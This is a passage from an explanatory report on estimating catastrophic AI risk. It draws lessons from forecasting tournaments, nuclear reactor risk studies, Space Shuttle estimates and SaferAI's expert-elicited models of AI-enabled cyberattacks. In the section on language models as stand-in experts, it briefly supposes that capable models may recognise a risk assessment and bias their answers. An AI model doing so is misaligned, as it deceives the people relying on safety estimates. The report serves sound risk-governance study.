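None of these results alone discredits the forecasts, since events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. The four together are more worrying. An analyst who treated the outcomes as independent and multiplied the superforecasters' probabilities would have got about one in 32,000, which is below a limit of one in 10,000, yet all four happened within three years. The outcomes are clearly not independent, because faster progress in language models makes each of them more likely. But a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps can contain the same error, and produce a very low figure from individual estimates that were only moderately wrong.

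Because of the same dependence, the four results count as little more than one surprise, so they are weak evidence that forecasters will always underestimate AI. Participants also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Errors about AI capabilities matter more for safety, however, because an expert who expects a dangerous ability in ten years will give too low a risk for next year if the ability arrives in two.

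Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to slow-moving trends and partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. As in the earlier Brier score example, a forecaster who always predicts no change scores very well on such questions until one of the events happens.

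The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Like the Delft data, this result supports using panels instead of single experts.

The tournament was also meant to show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it has not yet done so. Correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A regulator who kept only the most accurate quarter of participants would not have obtained a clearly higher or lower estimate of the risk. The result rests on only 38 questions, so it does not rule out a modest relationship. Still, neither a developer with a low risk estimate nor a critic with a high one can defend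 it by pointing to their forecasters' good scores on near-term questions.

Better short-term questions may not settle the disagreement about AI risk soon. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 22 people who disagreed about the risk spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The researchers expected one of the best questions, about whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, to close only about 5% of the gap. The next group of tournament questions also resolves in 2030, and may show whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years tend to hold a particular view of the long-range risks.

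## What nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight show about estimated accident rates

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimated the chance of disasters that had not yet happened, and some of those disasters have since occurred. These estimates test expert judgment more directly than seed questions, which cannot show how well experts judge a risk of one in 10,000 per year.

### How the Reactor Safety Study reached one in 20,000

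Early estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident disagreed too much to be useful. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian (Wellock, 2021), describes three. In 1957, a poll of experts gave about one in a million per reactor-year. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with little operating data could say only that an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. Another estimate combined judgement with failure data and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10<sup>16</sup>. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not publish the last two.

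In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team's report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. It combined event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. The team could then use the failure rates of a system's parts to calculate how often the whole system would fail, even if it never had.

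Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if two emergency pumps then both fail to start. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause such as a maintenance error disables both pumps, both fail about one time in 1,000. The accident is then about ten times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

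Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, or between once in 100,000 and once in 4,000. They expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant, and estimated the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year. In the executive summary, they wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people.

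### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but not how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty ranges were too narrow, because the team had too little data, treated common-cause failures badly and used some doubtful statistics. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

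Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a reactor, would all fail. They knew that a single rod failed about one time in 10,000. The probability of all three failing was therefore one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, or one in a million if 1% of single-rod failures had a cause that stopped every rod. The team took the geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The arithmetic mean would have been about 500 times higher, and there was little evidence for either extreme.

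Operating experience also suggested that the study was too optimistic about emergency shutdown. Operators testing a German reactor had found that its shutdown system did not work. Lewis and colleagues reported that this one failure in 659 reactor-years implied a failure probability four to five times higher than the study's. Manufacturers had been far more optimistic than the study. According to Wellock, General Electric had once put the chance of an accident in which shutdown failed at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

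The reviewers considered elicited probabilities necessary, and thought them reasonably trustworthy when engineers estimated single steps of a kind they had experience with. Nobody had given Rasmussen's team a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues expected very large errors only where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. One of the seven members, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned more broadly whether anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit already set by experience. A developer that wants to use expert estimates to show compliance with a strict AI risk threshold would have to do much the same thing.

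The NRC accepted the review's findings. In a January 1979 statement to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

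### Structured elicitation in NUREG-1150

The NRC's next major study, *NUREG-1150*, covered five plants and tried to correct the understated uncertainty. Published in 1990 after two drafts, it used probability distributions instead of single best guesses for the most important uncertain quantities. Where data or accepted models were lacking, it relied on structured expert elicitation.

Seven panels of three to ten experts each answered a group of questions, such as how a containment building would respond to the pressure of an accident. The experts came from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis trained them to express their knowledge as probabilities and warned them about overconfidence, and the experts practised on almanac questions with known answers. The organisers then presented the evidence and suggested ways to break each question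 into parts. The experts prepared and discussed their own analyses before giving their probability distributions. Analysts then drew repeated samples from these distributions and carried them through each stage of the calculation to obtain a range for each plant's risk.

The procedure made the judgements easier to inspect, but it did not test them as Cooke's classical model does, because the almanac questions were only practice. Careful elicitation did not make experts agree, either. The NRC had two sets of earthquake estimates for sites in the eastern United States, both based heavily on formally elicited judgement. It considered both methods fundamentally sound and reported the results separately.

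The NRC also listed factors that the calculations left out or could not measure well, including sabotage, some human errors, and differences in how seriously plant managers took safety. It warned readers to treat estimated risks at or below one in 10 million per reactor-year with caution, because events outside the study might matter more. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch for AI is the same probability. The NRC gave its warning even though engineers had studied reactors for decades.

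### The count of melted reactors

The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database. The best-known core melts happened at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, so it can count as one event or three. A broader count would include the partial melting of fuel at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

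| Accidents included | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 in about 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| The same accidents, with Fukushima as three | 5 in about 20,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| The same five reactors, plus Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent | 8 in about 20,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| American reactors only, as Apostolakis counted them | 1 in 3,839 | 2.6 in 10,000 |

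Rasmussen's central estimate was 0.5 in 10,000 reactor-years, and the top of his range was 2.5. The first count is three times the central estimate but inside the range, the second is exactly at the top, and the third is outside. If the central estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 8%. The chance of five or more independent melts would have been 0.4%, but the three at Fukushima had the same cause, an earthquake and tsunami.

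These figures are an imperfect test of the study, because it covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Fukushima is more relevant, because its reactors were of the same general type as one of the two that Rasmussen's team had studied, and the reviewers had doubted the team's conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But operators have made many changes since these accidents, so the historical rate may overstate the danger today.

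The central estimate was probably several times too low for the reactors that actually ran, and the range was too narrow, which fits what Lewis and colleagues concluded before any of the three accidents. The estimate was still much better than the one in a million that regulators had assumed. The study's defenders had expected the opposite error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. If that had been true of the core-melt frequency, the rate would have been around one in 240,000, and there would have been less than a 2% chance of even one melt in the American record.

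Even this long record is too short to show whether the average reactor met the American benchmark of one in 10,000. With three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 in 10,000.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and he asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers estimated roughly one in 100 and managers one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

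The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two flights ended in the loss of the crew: Challenger, and Columbia in 2003. That is a rate of one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of one in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure, but it is too short to confirm the engineers' figure precisely, since the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about one in 560 to one in 19.

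The best-supported estimate came from a range safety officer who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Some of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested one in 50 for mature rockets and thought that special care might bring the figure below one in 100. He doubted that one in 1,000 was possible with the technology of the day. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and argued that the probability of success in a crewed programme was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be.

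Even engineers could give poor estimates. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at one in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of the failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At about 500 seconds of running per mission, this gave a one in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission.

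Managers also treated warnings as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand what was happening. NASA had similarly relaxed its rules for cracked turbine blades in the main engines, until only a complete fracture counted as a failure.

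The second accident had a different cause. Foam from the external fuel tank hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Feynman had noted that nobody had studied the tank or the orbiter the way the commission studied the boosters and engines. An overall failure rate for rockets includes failures from causes that nobody has listed, which a sum of estimates for known problems leaves out. This is a reason to start from the record of similar systems, although an AI developer would first have to identify such systems.

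### Why testing cannot certify flight software

Engineers would have to test a program for about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets aviation's limit of one such failure per billion flight-hours. That is about 340,000 years for one copy, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once. If they changed the program, they would have to start again or argue that the change was harmless.

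The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They added that running several separately written versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one, does not avoid the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

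In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor starts with almost no opinion about a program, then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

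After 10,000 hours without failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without failing, and its chance of failing in the next hour is about one in 10,000. To claim that this hourly chance is one in a billion, the assessor needs either about a billion hours of operation or a very strong prior belief that the program is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini did not think that evidence about how software was written could justify such a strong belief.

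Regulators therefore accept flight software based on how it was developed. The industry standard, DO-178C, requires a stricter process for software whose failure could have more severe consequences. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code to written requirements, test the logic thoroughly and have other people check much of the work. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software that passes.

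This has worked well enough for airliners to become extremely safe, but it depends on the requirements being right. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

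### How regulators use the numbers

Nuclear regulators can work with uncertain estimates because they do not rely on them alone. Before the Reactor Safety Study, the AEC required designs that could withstand a list of specified accidents, with generous margins and several layers of protection. The NRC kept these requirements when it adopted probabilistic methods, so a reactor still has a containment building if an estimate turns out to be ten times too low.

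The estimates have mainly helped regulators decide where to look for weaknesses. In 1988 the NRC asked every nuclear plant operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all chose to use probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC described NUREG-1150 as "not the sole basis" for regulatory decisions, which also had to take account of existing rules, costs and other technical evidence.

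Peer review also became a larger part of the process. The NRC had admitted that its review of the Reactor Safety Study was inadequate. The first draft of NUREG-1150 received 55 sets of public comments and was reviewed by three committees, and the changes were so extensive that the staff told readers to stop using that draft. Another committee then spent about a year reviewing the second draft. Like the analysts, reviewers cannot observe the true accident rate, but they can find mistakes like the one in the control-rod calculation.

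Engineers still rely on expert judgement where they lack measured failure rates. The NRC's current guidance, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), recommends it where data are sparse or do not apply, or where an issue is too complex to model accurately. The resulting estimate combines a few elicited values with many measured ones, which engineers can keep updating as plants operate.

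*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combined probabilities for the broader range of risks with firm requirements meant to exclude unacceptable events.

### Which of these supports exist for AI

The biggest gap is in measured failure rates. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a neural network this way, and compares the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Developers can measure some useful rates, such as how often a safeguard blocks a test attack. But unlike a valve, a safeguard faces attackers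 who look for the cases in which it fails, so the rate measured in tests may not hold in use.

Physics also narrowed the problem for nuclear engineers. Rasmussen's team could not prove that they had found every path to disaster, but they knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and they understood what makes fuel melt. AI catastrophes have no single event that they all require. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, help a criminal group attack a power grid, or act against its own developer, and listing the steps in one case does little to identify the steps in the others.

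Firm requirements are also hard to transfer to AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that current models are too opaque to allow strong guarantees about their behaviour, and they call for research into AI systems with provable properties. The process used for flight software would not fill this gap, because it relies on tracing code to requirements, and a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from written instructions. Developers can still put barriers around a model, such as monitoring and limits on access. These serve a similar purpose to a containment building, but nobody has comparable evidence of how well they would work.

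Outside review is the easiest support for risk estimates for AI developers to copy, since it depends more on access and competent reviewers than on a mature science. Developers can also keep a record of near-failures. Feynman argued that if the true chance of disaster is not tiny, troubles and near-accidents should appear within a reasonable number of trials. A developer that claims an annual risk of one in 10,000, and then sees its safeguards fail in ways it had not predicted, should raise its estimate even if no harm results.

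Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless think the nuclear method is worth adapting. Their version asks assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This is a sensible response to the missing failure rates, though assessors must still rely mostly on judgement where those at a nuclear plant would use maintenance records.

### Neglected accident paths

Defenders of early risk estimates can reasonably argue that the analysis was useful even if the final number was wrong. In 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the AEC a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. The detailed analysis surprised him. Wellock recounts that it put the likelihood of core melts far higher than regulators had believed, and traced much of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures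 instead of the dramatic ruptures that had worried them. The study also identified a check valve as the main contributor to core-melt risk in one of the two reactors, and operators dealt with the problem at the affected plants.

Researchers who model AI-enabled cyberattacks cite this history as a reason to start before the data are good. The argument is sound for finding weaknesses, because a model can rank two attack paths correctly even if it gets both probabilities wrong by the same factor. But an error of that kind across all paths can reverse a finding that the total risk is below a threshold. The NRC drew the same distinction in 1979, when it allowed its staff to use the study to compare designs but rejected its figure for overall risk.

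A finding also has to reach the people who can act on it. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the study's results on small leaks and human error. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

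## Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks built from expert estimates

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published the fullest attempt so far to build a nuclear-style risk model for AI. Its researchers divided nine kinds of cyberattack into steps, estimated how much AI would help attackers with each step, and calculated the resulting damage. Cyberattacks are a favourable test case because they happen often, criminals already use AI for them, and victims can count much of the harm in dollars. If expert estimates cannot show compliance with a risk threshold for cyberattacks, they are unlikely to do so for biological weapons or loss of control, where there is much less data.

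### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example lists of these allow 560 combinations. They removed those that were unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or little affected by AI, and consulted four cybersecurity experts on the final nine. These range from an amateur tricking a small business into paying a false invoice to a state's best hackers stealing weapon designs from a defence contractor. Those in between include ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, and sabotage of electricity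 networks.

Next they build a risk model for each scenario, using the formula

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers estimate an attack's probability of success by dividing the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Its 14 categories include getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario does, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps.

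Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 cyberattacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who sets every factor at half its true value will get one-sixteenth of the true total.

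The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. SaferAI used incident reports and data from police, government agencies and security companies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test the review, Murray and colleagues sent one expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had altered along with their explanations. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer with only a 50% chance of noticing each altered figure would catch all three one time in eight.

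In the fourth step, the researchers choose measurements of AI ability that can serve as evidence about the factors. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. In the fifth step, the researchers ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

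Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. It fits a probability distribution to each estimate, draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of annual damage. Each run uses the answers of one expert, chosen at random, so every expert has equal weight.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI questioned its experts with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of structured expert elicitation. Experts first study and answer each question alone. They then discuss their answers as a group and privately give second estimates, which the organisers combine. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Letting experts choose their confidence level, instead of requiring a 90%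 range, is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

The questions had a standard form. Experts had to suppose that "an LLM [large language model] could perform all tasks up to task X" and estimate "the likelihood of event Y" if attackers used it. For example, X might be a coding task and Y a criminal group's success in developing a certain type of malware. Experts were to assume that the AI could solve task X and all easier tasks more than nine times out of ten, and to infer what else it could do.

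SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for a single scenario, in which a gang of about ten professional criminals attacks small companies with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that price, using human experts for all nine scenarios would cost around $90,000, which is very little for a frontier AI developer. The greater obstacle is finding enough people who understand both AI and cybercrime.

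Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave AI-assisted attackers a third of the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly did this. The group's average could also be wrong, and the study had no true values to check the experts' calibration against.

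### Damage at three levels of AI ability

Murray and colleagues report most of their results as multiples of the damage without AI, and stress that they are illustrations, not forecasts.

| AI available to attackers | What it can do | Estimated annual damage |
|---|---|---|
| None, or none that helps | Cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task used | Baseline |
| Best systems of late 2025 | Solves about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench | Above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios |
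| Saturates the benchmarks | Solves the hardest tasks used from both | Much higher again, with wider uncertainty in nearly every scenario |

The false-invoice scenario had the largest increase from late-2025 AI, because language models were already good at writing personalised emails and collecting information about victims. The middle row is now out of date because developers have since released much more capable models.

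In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the damage. SaferAI had used a language model in place of human experts for these scenarios, and the stated reason was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent reduction came from a change in how the estimator expressed uncertainty. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed the very high values that had raised the baseline's mean. A developer could easily mistake such a result for evidence that its system was harmless.

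In the scenario that human experts estimated, the mean damage was above the 75th percentile. If the distribution was roughly lognormal, the mean must have been at least 2.5 times the median. The tail also grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense because experts had seen what late-2025 systems could do but had to imagine the effects of stronger ones. This widening makes compliance harder to show as AI improves, because even if the best guess stayed the same, the wider range would be more likely to include the limit.

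The figures are also in the wrong form for comparison with a risk threshold. Expected damage of $1 million a year could mean a certain loss of $1 million or a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic $10 billion loss. Murray and colleagues intend their method to support statements such as "X% probability of >$Y" in annual damage, but the cyber models mainly give expected values. The modellers acknowledge that decision-makers might prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss.

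By Markov's inequality, the probability that damage reaches a given amount is at most the expected damage divided by that amount. To show with this rule that the annual risk of a $10 billion loss is below one in 10,000, a developer would have to show that expected damage is below $1 million a year. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against large companies, a single ransom averages about that much. A developer would therefore need good information about the extreme end of the damage distribution, where the estimates are weakest. Murray and colleagues say that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, and that the method probably underestimates total risk if a few attacks cause most of the harm.

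SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions without further validation. They are more confident in comparisons, such as which attack steps AI helps with most.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Because human experts were scarce, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios. The researchers gave it five personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. They also had it estimate the effect in the small-company ransomware scenario, to compare its estimates with those of the nine people.

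The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the simulation multiplies the factors. If a language model were 6% too low on each of seven steps, its probability of a successful attack would be 35% too low. If it were also 70% too low on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack, its estimate of total damage would be nearly 60 times too low. The actual gap was smaller, but in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was still more than ten times the language model's.

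Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The difference matters for a compliance claim because a developer that replaced the experts with a language model would have obtained a much lower estimate of the risk. The language model's estimates were also less uncertain than the experts', and its damage estimates were sometimes lower for a more capable AI, which contradicts the question's premise that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

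Lorenz and Fritz report stronger agreement from their own panels of language models. On three benchmarks, the panels' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values. The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, which covered cybersecurity and the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise. The panels' estimates improved with more evidence.

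A high correlation shows that the panels can tell larger values from smaller ones, but not that their estimates are at the right level. Estimates that are always ten times too low have a correlation of 1 with the true values, but they would put a risk of 5 in 10,000 at 0.5 in 10,000, below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Language models do have one clear advantage over human experts. Lorenz and Fritz point out that analysts can remove a piece of evidence and run the panel again to see how much the estimate depended on it, whereas a human expert cannot forget a test result they have already seen. But a developer could also, at almost no cost, try different models, personas and instructions until it got a low figure, so a regulator would have to fix these choices in advance too.

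A more basic objection is that the method is circular. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, note that the language models giving the estimates are built in the same way as the systems under assessment. If such models generally underrate what AI can do, the estimate will contain the same mistake. More capable models may also recognise that they are in a risk assessment and bias their answers. Jackson and colleagues do not rule out using language models, because few human experts are available, but they want much more validation and continued human oversight. For now, language models could help experts find questions worth debating, but a low estimate from one should carry little weight in a safety case.

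### Many narrow questions or one direct question

SaferAI's method uses dozens of narrow questions to estimate total risk. One critic has argued that it would be more accurate to describe a new AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly how much damage it is likely to cause in a year.

The critic's main reason is that a fixed formula leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will launch more. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software, but may not fix them before attackers learn of them. An expert who answers the direct question can take all of this into account, along with everything else they know about a system, whereas SaferAI's questions describe it only by the hardest benchmark task it can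 solve.

SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. They cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which refers to three studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which dividing a question into parts gave better estimates. Experts who are asked a direct question may also imagine different scenarios, so their answers may not be about the same thing. A single total also does not show which steps contribute most to the risk, which defenders need to know.

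SaferAI's researchers added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions, arguing that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula that combines the steps, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. The researchers answered that experts may disagree about the total only because they are imagining different scenarios.

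Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different uses. The narrow questions are better for finding weak points and for letting outsiders check the reasoning. A compliance claim is about total risk, including the risk from attacks that the model leaves out, and only the direct question covers that total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a step into specific pathways will inevitably miss some possibilities that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Anyone who builds a total from narrow answers therefore still has to add the argument doubt.

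A weakness of the direct question is that nobody can see how an expert reached the answer. The critic accepted this and wanted experts to explain their reasoning, with rough calculations if necessary. SaferAI's researchers were unsure whether the gains from narrow questions remain once the answers are multiplied together. They would like to ask both kinds of question and use the direct answers to correct the detailed models, but have not had the time or money.

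*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research institute GovAI, comes close to this combination. It covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, and it uses historical cases, a risk model and a pilot survey. The survey, conducted in 2025, asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters directly about the overall outcome. When they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools, their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

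The first of these results is already in the form a risk threshold requires. The survey was small and its estimates were very uncertain, so it could not have shown compliance with a strict limit. But it shows that organisers can ask for the right quantity directly, alongside a more detailed model. If the two methods gave totals that differed by a factor of ten, a regulator would know that at least one was unreliable.

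### Linked steps, missing defences and imperfect benchmarks

The total from a model like SaferAI's also depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that uncertainty about each factor is independent of uncertainty about the others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume this but are rarely justified in doing so, because an AI that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it.

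Suppose an attack has five steps, and an expert does not know whether a new AI is any good at hacking. If it is, attackers will succeed at each step 90% of the time. If it is not, they will succeed 10% of the time. With even odds between the two, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying five averages gives a 3% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But the AI is either good at all five steps or bad at all five, so the correct answer is

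(0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.1<sup>5</sup>) / 2 ≈ 0.30

The assumption of independence has made the risk look ten times smaller than it is.

SaferAI partly avoids this problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. An expert who did this perfectly in the example would say 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third, because early successes suggest that the AI is good at hacking. Few people could adjust this way by intuition across 50 estimates. The models also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though Murray and colleagues expect more criminals to attempt an attack that is more likely to work.

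Adding these links would require many more estimates. A model with five factors has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Participants in the 2026 workshop warned that the extra estimates could be too uncertain to be worth including.

Other assumptions make the risk look higher. SaferAI keeps defences fixed while attackers' AI improves, because attackers usually adopt new technology faster. It also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined people can still get around the safeguards on the most advanced systems. These choices are reasonable for studying what attackers might do, but they leave out what is usually a developer's main argument for compliance, that its safeguards prevent misuse. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which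 someone would also have to estimate.

The benchmarks are a poor match for many of the steps. SaferAI examined more than 20 benchmarks and found none that met its criteria for social engineering, the use of deception to make people reveal passwords or transfer money. Experts had to infer an AI's skill at deception from its performance on hacking puzzles and software vulnerabilities.

Even where the match is better, a benchmark score may not fit the question that experts answered. The experts assumed that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all easier ones, but real systems are less consistent. SaferAI had language models help rank 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI system for which it had results found five of the vulnerabilities, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. To fit these results to the model, the researchers added up the ranks and treated the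 system as able to find the 14 easiest vulnerabilities and none of the others. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

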